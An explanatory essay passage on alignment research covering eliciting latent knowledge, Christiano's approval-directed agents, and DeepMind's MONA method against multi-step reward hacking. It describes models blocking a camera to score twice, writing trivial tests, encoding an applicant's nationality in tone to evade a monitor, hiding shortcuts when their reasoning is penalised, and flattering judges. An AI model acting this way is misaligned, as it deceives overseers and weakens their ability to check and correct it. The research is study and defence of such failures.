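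The natural way to find out what the predictor knows is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only when they are confident of what happened, so the training examples come from simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer truthfully in hard situations.

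Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether it lies inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* takes the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

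In every training example the person's belief is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the evidence would fool a person, and those examples cannot be in the training data because nobody could label them correctly. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator scores higher. For example, if people mislabel ten videos out of a thousand, a perfect translator is marked wrong on those ten, while a perfect simulator repeats the mistakes and is marked right every time.

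In the terms of Lang and colleagues' model, a human simulator reports the judge's own belief B. If the judge who already suspects a hidden failure with 50% probability asked about a silent log, the simulator would answer 50%, and the judge would learn nothing. The simulator would also give the most favorable answers about the actions that look best to a person, so the system would have the same incentive to tamper with the camera as before.

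The argument shows only that the usual training cannot rule out a human simulator, not that it would produce one. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor already understands the scene. But they wanted methods that hold up in the worst case, so they would propose a training method and then look for any conceivable system on which it would fail. Their test case assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. Real models are messier, but the researchers doubted that this would make honesty easier to train.

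The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to reward reporters in training when their answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator uses only what a person could see, so its answers should vary less than a translator's as that state changes. However, a reporter could also earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible events that fit the video. Its answers would vary a great deal but contain no more information than a person's guess.

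Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI notes in its own *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the most common way to find out what a model has worked out is to ask it in some form, which is reasonable in some contexts but would fail with a human simulator. Other researchers try to give the judge more information, for instance by using AI critics that point out flaws.

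Hidden work matters more when models take account of their judge, as the late o3 snapshot did. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task also depends partly on its beliefs about oversight. A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a judge can see how it reached its result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on that reasoning. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

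## What were approval-directed agents meant to fix?

In 2014, seven years before the work on latent knowledge, Christiano proposed a kind of AI agent that would have no reason to mislead its judge. Most thinking about AI safety at the time concerned *goal-directed* systems, which have an objective and choose whatever actions advance it. If developers get the objective slightly wrong, a capable system has a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction, because correction would get in the way of the objective. Researchers were mostly asking how to find the right objective when Christiano asked whether an agent could work without one.

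The proposal, which survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website for explaining AI alignment, involves a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Hugh does not have to rate anything while Arthur works, because Arthur acts on a prediction of which actions Hugh would approve of after considering them. A goal-directed agent would instead work out which results Hugh wants and then look for any action that produces them.

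Christiano described three ways a program might make the prediction. In the easiest case, the programmers already have a system that can put a probability on any sentence. They use it to predict how Hugh would rate each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In a harder case, the system can handle only exact mathematical statements, so the programmers have to write down Hugh's reflection as an algorithm. In the third case, which Christiano considered harder still, the system only learns from examples, so the examples have to define Hugh's approval. Hugh rates some actions, possibly including ones Arthur did not take, and Arthur predicts his ratings of the rest. Christiano would not have trusted this version in a high-stakes situation, but he later came to see it as the one to aim for. It is also the closest of the three to how developers now build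 AI systems.

### Choosing the approved action

An agent that ranks actions by approval can behave very differently from one that tries to win approval. Suppose Arthur can either do Hugh's accounts or spend the afternoon flattering him, and flattery makes Hugh rate everything more generously.

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is now | Rating from Hugh after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts | 0.6 | 0.9 |
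| Flatter Hugh | 0.3 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will receive chooses to flatter Hugh, because it gets 0.7 for flattering him and only 0.6 for doing the accounts while he is unflattered. Arthur compares the two actions within a single column, where Hugh's mood is the same for both. Doing the accounts is rated higher in both columns, so Arthur does the accounts whatever mood it expects Hugh to be in, and it gains nothing by raising all of Hugh's ratings.

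Christiano drew the same contrast with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its total future reward and would take control of the reward signal if it could. Arthur has no such incentive, as long as manipulation does not change how Hugh ranks Arthur's possible actions.

Stronger manipulation could change the order. Suppose flattery would alter Hugh so much that he afterwards rated the accounts 0.2 and flattery 0.9. If Arthur gives probability p to the rating coming from the altered Hugh, the expected ratings are

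accounts: 0.6 − 0.4p

flattery: 0.3 + 0.6p

Arthur chooses flattery once p exceeds 30%, but p depends on what Arthur expects to do. If it expects to flatter Hugh, p is high and it flatters him, and if it expects to do the accounts, p is low and it does them. Christiano pointed out a more sinister version, in which Arthur obeys an intruder now because it expects the intruder to enter false ratings later, and this obedience is how the intruder gets the access to enter them.

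A simple fix is to predict the ratings Hugh would give if the action never happened, which means using only the first column. Steven Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), explains this with a comparison by Abram Demski. An agent built to maximize the output of its scoring formula can edit the formula. If it evaluates plans with its present formula instead, it has no reason to make the edit, because the edit achieves nothing that the present formula rewards. Similarly, an agent that uses the present Hugh to evaluate plans rejects a plan to brainwash him, because the present Hugh objects to it.

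### What the design offered

Christiano wanted above all to avoid decisions that nobody could later undo. A goal-directed system might never correct a wrong goal, or a bad way of weighing evidence or handling risk. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, commits to very little in advance. When something unforeseen happens, Arthur does what Hugh, its overseer, would approve of in that situation, and Hugh can approve changes to Arthur's reasoning, its design and even who oversees it.

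Judging actions is also easier for Hugh than judging outcomes. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that judging a whole future might require a person to evaluate billions of years of history in societies as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Arthur can rule out a plan to dissect the user's brain to learn the user's preferences just by predicting that the user would say no. If Hugh has firmly told Arthur to shut down, and would rate shutting down highest, Arthur shuts down even if it believes it could help more by continuing.

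The other main advantage was that mistakes should do limited harm. If the overseer, Hugh, was apathetic and rated actions superficially, Christiano expected the agent, Arthur, to do lazy work that somebody would soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal would instead pursue it energetically and have a reason to hide the problem. Arthur would hide a mistake only if Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it.

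"Deliberately" seems too strong. The judges in Lang and colleagues' software example rewarded concealment without meaning to, because they rated logs and hiding errors made the logs look better. Hugh is better placed if he rates the command itself, because he can read the characters that discard the error messages. But if he carelessly considers only how the log will look, he will reward concealment as the judges did, and Arthur will hide its errors. Carelessness that only makes ratings noisy is fairly harmless, but it is more dangerous when it makes Hugh reliably prefer work that looks tidy.

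### The weaker of Arthur and Hugh

Christiano admitted a drawback of this design at the outset. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions. A chess program built this way plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves would win.

Christiano gave several reasons why the limit is less severe than it sounds. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so one Hugh can oversee any number of agents. Arthur can also act on what Hugh would think after far more time than anyone could spend on a real decision. The imagined Hugh can have computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play the chess program should examine next. A program that makes billions of these choices, each with Hugh's full attention, could play much better than Hugh.

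Agents and overseers could also improve together. Arthur might advise Hugh, help him specify a better overseer, or become the overseer of a more powerful successor. Christiano expected this process to work if the early overseers approved of such upgrades and could recognise a real improvement. It later became the basis of *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), in which a person working with AI assistants trains a better assistant, and the process repeats.

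The more powerful these replies make the imagined Hugh, the less evidence Arthur has about what he would say, because nobody has watched a person think for a thousand years with a hundred assistants. Long reflection might also change Hugh. Christiano worried that Hugh could stop caring about the real world or decide he was living in a simulation. It is safer to imagine Hugh thinking for a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, but this gives him less of an advantage over an ordinary judge.

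*Abstract approval-direction* sets a more precise standard for how capable Hugh has to be. He needs to know everything Arthur knows, but he doesn't need to know more. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes. To guide Arthur well, Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to hold it, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think. He doesn't need to find out where the diamond is.

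Hugh can even cause trouble by knowing more than Arthur. In an example from the original proposal, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh should judge the decision by what Arthur knew or make his ratings reflect the stakes, and preferably do both. For example, if he rates needless caution 0.995 instead of 0, staying put has an expected rating of about 0.995, so Arthur stays put.

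The opposite case, in which Arthur knows more than Hugh, is harder. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing new nanotechnology and considers a plan involving physics its overseer has never heard of. The overseer cannot rate the plan until somebody explains it, and a prediction of the overseer's rating would reflect only what the overseer knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu's reporter was meant to meet the same need, since an honest reporter would tell Hugh what Arthur has worked out.

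In a later post on Arbital, Christiano accepted that users have to be roughly the intellectual peers of their systems. They could keep up by using other AI systems as advisers, and could take days to evaluate a decision that an AI made in seconds. The system would not take an action if people could not understand how it helped them. This makes the design safer but rules out any benefit that nobody can explain to Hugh.

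### Actions Hugh would rate highly by mistake

So far Hugh has been limited but not gullible, whereas real overseers make mistakes. Arthur looks for the action with the highest rating, and how often it finds one of Hugh's mistakes depends partly on how many actions it can choose from. Suppose that, even after long thought, Hugh rates one action in a million above every good action although it is harmful. If Arthur chooses among ten actions, the chance that one of them is such an action is about one in a hundred thousand. If an action consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, there are about a million possible actions, and on average one of them fools Hugh. Arthur takes any such action because it has the highest rating. A message of a few paragraphs has so many possible versions that some would almost certainly fool any reader.

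Predicting Hugh's response instead of asking him does not remove this problem, because an accurate prediction includes his mistakes. Arthur has no reason to drug the real Hugh, but it may choose an action whose description misleads the imagined Hugh. The full problem returns when developers collect real ratings to train on. *Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges that the system would then produce actions whose description alone could distort a person's judgment, and notes that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

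In 2014 Christiano proposed an answer to this problem. Arthur has to think a great deal to predict Hugh's ratings and come up with good options. If it chooses those thoughts because they lead to higher ratings, then Hugh's rating is its goal after all. Christiano therefore wanted Arthur to choose its internal steps by approval as well, carrying out a calculation because Hugh would approve of that calculation. Hugh would not approve of a search for sentences that confuse him, so Arthur would not run one. Christiano thought such an agent might serve Hugh better than one that maximised his approval.

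This answer removes the most dangerous behaviour, in which a capable system studies its judge for weaknesses. It also divides big decisions into small ones, and a step with ten options gives Arthur much less room to find a mistake in Hugh's judgment than a finished essay does. But it works only if Hugh can recognise a bad way of thinking, which is not always easy. For example, writing a hundred drafts and keeping the one Hugh would rate highest is best-of-n, which favours the drafts he overrates. Hugh might still approve of it, because it seems diligent and no step is an attempt to fool him. To avoid this mistake, he would have to know that selecting strongly on his own ratings is risky, and approve of writing only a few drafts or of checking them in some other way.

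Hugh's approval of each step also doesn't guarantee that he would approve of the whole. Christiano argued that it does if Hugh is coherent, much as steps that each advance a goal also advance it together. But people are often incoherent, and may accept a series of small changes that they would have refused as a single large one. Christiano also noted that a system built from approved parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he saw this as an advantage because it lets the system outperform Hugh. It is an advantage only if the approved steps can be trusted without checking where they lead.

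The largest gap is between this design and the systems developers can build. Every program rests on operations that nobody evaluates one by one, such as moving a number from one part of memory to another. Christiano allowed for this by letting programmers choose the rules for these low-level operations in advance, but in a neural network, training sets almost all the rules. *Abstract approval-direction* distinguishes between making each internal decision to get the final action rated highly and rating each decision separately by what Hugh would think of it. Christiano preferred the second standard, but warned that developers may unintentionally use the first if their method for rating internal decisions is too crude.

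Ordinary training comes close to the first standard. It adjusts a network's internal calculations based on how they affect the output's score, regardless of whether Hugh would approve of them. Christiano thought even the first standard would be acceptable, mainly because a mistaken theory of rational choice could do little damage within a single action. That argument doesn't address actions that Hugh overrates, since the first standard rewards any internal calculation that finds them.

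A language model's written reasoning is a rough version of the second standard, because a person or another model can read the steps and rate them. But the written steps may leave out some of the model's reasoning. Google's training run suggests that rating the steps can also teach a model to write steps that get high ratings.

Christiano's answer therefore describes an agent that would not exploit Hugh, but not how to build one. In the original post, he called how to build one probably the most important question for further work, and guessed that the outcome would depend on how AI developed. He also doubted that anyone could produce approval-directed agents by searching among systems whose inner workings they did not understand. He later withdrew that doubt, but how to control what such a search finds remained an open question.

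### The child who wants a good report

In 2022, Alex Turner, who had earlier argued that reward need not become a system's goal, made the most direct criticism of such designs. The argument concerns agents whose goal is a favourable evaluation from a real or imagined judge. Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing whatever the mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well.

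At first the two children behave alike. Then the first child learns that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher marks than she should to plans that involve spending time near the teacher, and the child begins to favour those plans. If the child became vastly more intelligent, it would look for flaws in its model of the mother and might find some strange string of symbols that made the model return a mark of ten million instead of eight or nine. The second child can also make mistakes, but it has no reason to look for them, and it drops any plan that it thinks would involve less work.

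Turner counted approval-directed agents among the designs that this argument rules out, though the problem should be mild when an agent chooses from a small set of actions. If an action can be as rich as a three-paragraph description in English, Turner expected a smart agent to find descriptions that exploit the judge. A cleverer judge seemed unlikely to help enough. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a judge that was secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the judge was somewhat smarter than the agent. Turner objected to the finished agent's goal, which leaves open the option of using a judge's ratings to train an agent with a different goal.

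Critics replied that somebody still has to give the second child the right values. The mother might accidentally raise a child who loves difficult work, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse grades. They argued that a very intelligent agent with a slightly wrong value could do as much damage as one that exploits a judge. They also argued that a judge only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot find its mistakes. Turner answered that somewhat inaccurate values can still lead to good results, as a parent's imperfect love does. He said that an agent that searches for high ratings, however, can be ruined by one badly overrated plan.

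The disagreement therefore depends on how accurate an agent's values have to be and how accurate its judge has to be, and nobody has measured either for very capable systems. Turner's position on the judge is well supported when the agent searches widely, as the arithmetic of twenty yes-or-no choices shows. On values, the argument about the two children assumes that the mother managed to produce the second child, and learning how to do that is much of what alignment researchers are working on.

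With his answer about internal steps, Christiano tried to make Arthur unlike the first child. A child who thought only in ways the mother approved of would not study her weaknesses. If Christiano's version worked, it would avoid Turner's objection, but Arthur would have something close to a value of its own, such as an aversion to tricking Hugh. Both proposals need an agent whose thinking is not aimed at getting a high rating.

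Byrnes suggests that some people already work this way. Someone who admires an honest friend and takes pride in being honest may badly want that friend's approval, but will not usually lie to win it, even if the lie is sure to succeed. When they consider lying, they imagine the friend's disgust, and the plan becomes unattractive. The imagined friend evaluates the plan at the moment of choice, as the present Hugh is supposed to. Byrnes treats this as evidence that an intelligent mind can have such a motive, but offers no method for giving it to a machine.

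The analogy may fail for a system far more powerful than the people who judge it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) presents a dialogue on this question between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest partly because they imagine being caught, and a powerful enough AI could be certain that nobody would catch it. The optimist replies that people also try to live up to dead or fictional figures, who can neither catch them nor be fooled. The pessimist answers that people tend to lose their way when they lack real contact with others or have unchecked power over them. Byrnes leaves the matter open. At most, the human case shows that such a motive is possible, and it is little evidence of how stable the motive would be in a machine.

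### Learning what Hugh would say

Even if Arthur has the right motives, it needs to predict Hugh well enough. Christiano argued on Arbital that a rough prediction would be enough. The argument covers three kinds of agent that Christiano called *act-based agents*: those that take the action the user would approve of most, those that do what the user would tell them to do, and those that take the action the user would prefer. An agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to know that its user would not approve of being killed. An agent that is roughly right will also ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating them, which gives people the chance to correct its remaining errors. Christiano compared the right interpretation of human preferences to the middle of a large crater, which an agent will eventually reach if it lands anywhere inside.

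Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, doubted that predictions would generalise this safely. As Christiano summarised the objection, a predictor might explain Hugh's everyday decisions by assuming that he systematically maximises some quantity. It would be slightly wrong about the quantity or about how Hugh reasons about it. In a new situation, that error might lead it to predict that Hugh would approve of something irreversible, such as killing the users.

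Christiano was not persuaded, because a person would find that prediction comically bad. The main question was whether it looks so bad only because people are good at understanding other people. Christiano thought a machine could also learn to avoid making it, since people constantly explain what they would refuse to do. The predictor does not have to get a strange case right, as long as it recognises that it is uncertain and asks.

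Language models have made this reply stronger than it was when Christiano gave it, because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which people say what they object to. But Ryan Carey pointed out in a comment on the same post that the crater argument may hold for actions like those people normally take, while an optimising agent will leave that range and find strange extremes, where a predictor may be wrong. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves support his point on a small scale. If the search is strong, ordinary errors in the predictor are enough to cause this failure, even without the absurd theory of what people want that Yudkowsky feared.

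Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how researchers should respond to such doubts. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano considered an instruction to paint all the cars pink. An act-based agent would treat the instruction as evidence about which steps its user would approve of. It would also learn from the user's reactions that plans with huge side effects are unacceptable, so nobody would have to define a side effect in advance. Christiano wanted to turn as many safety problems as possible into learning problems and then find out by experiment which were hard. Yudkowsky worried that the experiments might not settle the question in time. A simple system might fail in ways that its supporters expected better prediction to fix, or it might succeed only because the test problems resembled its training problems. Either way, the crucial assumption would remain untested until a system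 was powerful enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky did not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel.

The experimental route required a version of Arthur that people could train, and Christiano later described one. Most of the time the agent just acts, but occasionally it sends a description of its proposed action to a person, who scores it with the help of other AI systems. Training teaches the agent to choose the action that would score highest if somebody reviewed it. The imagined Hugh had as long as he needed, but this reviewer has days at most, and Christiano considered it an open question whether that is long enough to understand what a capable system is doing. The agent's score still comes from a judgment of a single action, with no credit for anything the action later causes. Later training methods such as Google DeepMind's MONA keep that feature, and researchers can test how much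 protection it gives.

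## Do approval-based training methods stop models from gaming the judge?

Approval-based training methods stop some kinds of gaming but not others, depending mainly on how many steps the gaming takes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned Christiano's idea into a training method, MONA, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. *Single-step reward hacking* is one undesired action that earns a high reward, such as an answer that flatters the user. *Multi-step reward hacking* needs at least two actions that earn a high reward only in combination, such as covering a camera and then cheating where the camera would have seen it.

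Tricks that take several steps are harder to catch, because an early step can weaken the checks on later ones. Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that no person understands. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first thought it was a mistake. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins is a good one. But when the reward is only a proxy, a strange strategy that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the scoring, and the judge may not be able to tell which.

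### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected sum over later steps of γᵏ × (reward k steps later)

Here r is the reward for the present step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum with a forecast:

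r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can spend days on this estimate, commission research or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at what happened after the action. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer.

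Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only that each test is correct, so easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1. The program then passes all the easy tests, which earns 1, but only 70% of the thorough ones, which earns 0.7. Ordinary training reinforces writing easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.1 rather than 0.8. MONA counts only the 0.1 when it trains the test-writing step, so the model has no reason to make the tests easy, even though the overseer never noticed the problem. The model also has no reason to make them thorough unless the overseer values thoroughness.

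### What the agent gains by influencing

Theorem 3.1 of the paper generalizes this. An agent has a *control incentive* over X if it could score higher by controlling X directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action through X to a reward that counts towards its objective.

In ordinary training, an action affects every later situation in the task, and every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all of them. Under MONA, the action still affects later situations, but nothing that happens later affects a reward that counts. The agent therefore has a control incentive only over the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. Even an agent that knows how to block a camera now and cheat later gains nothing in training from doing so.

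Approval is on that list, so the agent can still gain by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the training signal, so a model that had acquired its own goals could still plan several steps ahead to pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Richard Ngo's earlier critique of short-sighted training.

### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same feedback at each step. The methods differed only in whether rewards from later steps influenced the training of earlier ones.

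The first setting resembles the example above. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated each test for correctness and validity, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The researchers measured true quality with separate tests that the model never saw. Gemini had already been trained extensively on such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

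Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but the resulting code did worse on the hidden tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list, and it kept improving on the hidden tests. These differences held across ten training runs of each method.

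The second setting tests whether a model can hide its reasoning from a monitor. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The monitor, a second model, penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the synthetic applications, the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality always did. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

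The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to describe similar finances in a warmer or more sceptical tone depending on nationality, and then to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

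The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality in the tone. They think the original model already avoided mentioning nationality, so training reached the disguised version first. Models can therefore learn to hide their reasoning without pressure from a monitor, so a monitor flagging nothing is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

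The third setting is a small simulated grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it sees one fall in. The agent earns a point per box, so it can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarises the data that Farquhar and colleagues released from a version with a neural network:

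| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA's approval here was calculated from what an ideal agent would achieve, so the overseer was perfect. Farquhar and colleagues also took a simpler version of the agent, added random errors to the approval, and trained it over a longer time horizon. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common, but they also helped the agent finish the task when approval was poor. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. The horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the simplest trick takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

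The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. The change in incentives was enough to remove an existing hack, so the result can't be explained by the agent never having tried it.

The researchers designed these settings to produce multi-step hacking, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would matter in ordinary use. In another setting, two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents often tried to coordinate during training but eventually settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent.

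### When the overseer looks at outcomes

The ban on observed outcomes was essential. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment, but a model that was no longer being trained made the loan decision from each summary, and the result became the summary's approval. The summarizing model was still trained only one step ahead, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the tone affected the frozen model's decisions. In terms of Theorem 3.1, the outcome had become part of a reward that counts, so the future could again affect the objective.

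Many sensible ways of improving an overseer carry some of this risk. Farquhar and colleagues rank several designs by safety. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help it finish the task itself. A less restrictive one predicts how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. They used this kind in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. A prediction market might give better forecasts, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was going to succeed. The least safe overseer waits for the real outcome, which turns MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning.

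Scoring decisions without looking at their outcomes can also reward harmful ones. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes agents that learned to run a business. The researchers first scored each morning's onion order separately. The scores rose, but the business's net value over 90 days fell. The scoring favoured aggressive orders, and storage docks turned away deliveries they had no room for, up to 306 cases in a quarter in early prototypes. The researchers solved this by scoring the whole quarter, so that fees and spoiled stock reduced the reward. An overseer could have corrected the scores without seeing the outcome, but only by foreseeing that the docks would fill up.

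*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an exact condition for when scoring each step leads to the best final outcome, which is that no action with a worse outcome scores as high as the best one. The overseer in the test-writing example breaks this condition because it gives easy and thorough tests the same score. But meeting the condition would not have prevented the hack, since the measured outcome was whether the program passed the model's own tests.

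Whether to reward steps or outcomes therefore depends on which measure developers trust more. Quarterly profit is hard to fake if the agent cannot alter the business's accounts, so the outcome is the better guide there. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA when the outcome measure is flawed and nobody can reliably check the steps that led to the outcome.

A direct rival to MONA lets people judge with hindsight. A person rating advice can only guess how it will turn out, and an AI system can influence that guess. *RLHS* (2025) therefore shows the person a simulation of what happens after the conversation before collecting the rating, and argues mathematically that this generally reduces misalignment. The method addresses a problem that MONA does not, in which one persuasive answer earns a high rating and then serves the person badly. Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight restores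 the incentive to arrange outcomes that look good over several steps. They would rather keep ratings based on foresight and deal with single misleading answers by other means.

The two remedies protect against different mistakes. Hindsight seems the better choice for a chatbot recommending a product, because the product's faults show up soon and the chatbot has little control over what the customer sees later. It is riskier for an agent that runs for weeks and can change the records people use to judge the result.

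### Tricks that take one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the programming setting, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. A flattering answer also takes one step, so sycophancy remains. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to raters' preferences, which MONA's shorter horizon does not change. Under the paper's assumptions of unlimited data and exact optimisation, sycophancy persists even when the reward model learns those preferences perfectly.

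Models also don't need a long horizon to find such tricks. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations. Many of the same exploits appeared in both, including stacking several questions in one reply and framing questions as a choice of options. Tricks that raise the reward within one reply would survive under MONA.

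Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. They advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that a single step cannot do unacceptable damage. A very capable system might need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

Even easily spotted hacks may do harm. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite research suggesting that learned reward hacking can spread to deception and sabotage of research. Their remedy does not rely on approval. When a monitor detects a hack during training, their method confines what the model learns from it to a set of parameters that they delete afterwards. Deleting these parameters also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, though so far only in small models with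 simple monitors. The method could in principle complement MONA, because it can target hacks within a single step.

### Good strategies the overseer cannot foresee

MONA also prevents models from learning some good behaviour. AlphaGo would probably not have learned Move 37 if its training had depended on strong players approving each move in advance. Google DeepMind (2025) presents this restriction as MONA's purpose, since the method is meant to keep AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans.

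MONA restricts an agent less than training it to copy a human expert would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the reward an expert could expect to collect afterwards, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert from every situation. It can earn more because it picks the best available action at each step, including actions the expert can judge but would not have thought of. If approval instead equals the reward expected from perfect play afterwards, the agent plays perfectly. Both results concern measured reward, so they do not rule out single-step hacking.

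MONA also does not guarantee the absence of multi-step hacks. A step might look good to the overseer for ordinary reasons and also happen to set up a trick, which the agent could then exploit with a second step. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a trick this way than to find one by searching for it. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix, and suggested monitoring those systems more closely first. They saw MONA as preparation for systems that could learn to get around the monitors.

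The perfect overseer in the grid experiment is hard to replace with one that learns from data. Heath trained classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to camera-blocking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training was also hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most results came from a single run. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, which an overseer facing an unknown trick would not have. It is therefore unclear whether a realistic overseer can be good enough to teach the task without being easy to exploit.

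### The 2014 proposal, RLHF and MONA compared

| | Christiano's 2014 proposal | Ordinary RLHF | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose rating | An imagined overseer, Hugh | Annotators or users | An overseer, who may be a person or an AI model |
| How considered | Hours of thought or more | Seconds to minutes | As much thought as developers can afford, but no sight of the outcome |
| What the judge rates | An action, and ideally the thinking behind it | A finished answer | One step, including its likely usefulness later |
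| Predicted or maximised | The agent predicts the rating and takes the action with the highest prediction | A reward model predicts the rating, and training maximises the prediction | Training maximises the rating, one step at a time |
| Persuading the judge | Open if the description of an action can mislead Hugh | Open | Open within a step |
| Hiding things | Mostly closed if Hugh examines the action and the thinking behind it | Open | Open within a step, but tricks spread over several steps earn nothing extra |
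| Using unnoticed errors | Open for mistakes that survive long thought | Open | Open within a step |

RLHF on single answers already optimizes only one step ahead, because nothing that happens after an answer is scored changes its score. If it still teaches models to mislead their judges, making training short-sighted cannot fix those failures. They bear directly on the problem that approval-direction leaves unsolved, which is how to stop a single action from earning more approval than it deserves. Some of the failures might disappear with more careful ratings, since RLHF judges are more hurried than the overseers Christiano and Farquhar's team had in mind.

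## Does RLHF teach models to convince rather than to be correct?

RLHF can teach a model to make its wrong answers more convincing, at least when the judge has little chance of checking them. It is much less certain that this happens when the judge can check. The best-known evidence is an experiment with paid human judges by Wen and colleagues, published at ICLR 2025. Other researchers later found serious faults in the training for two of its three settings and milder faults in the third.

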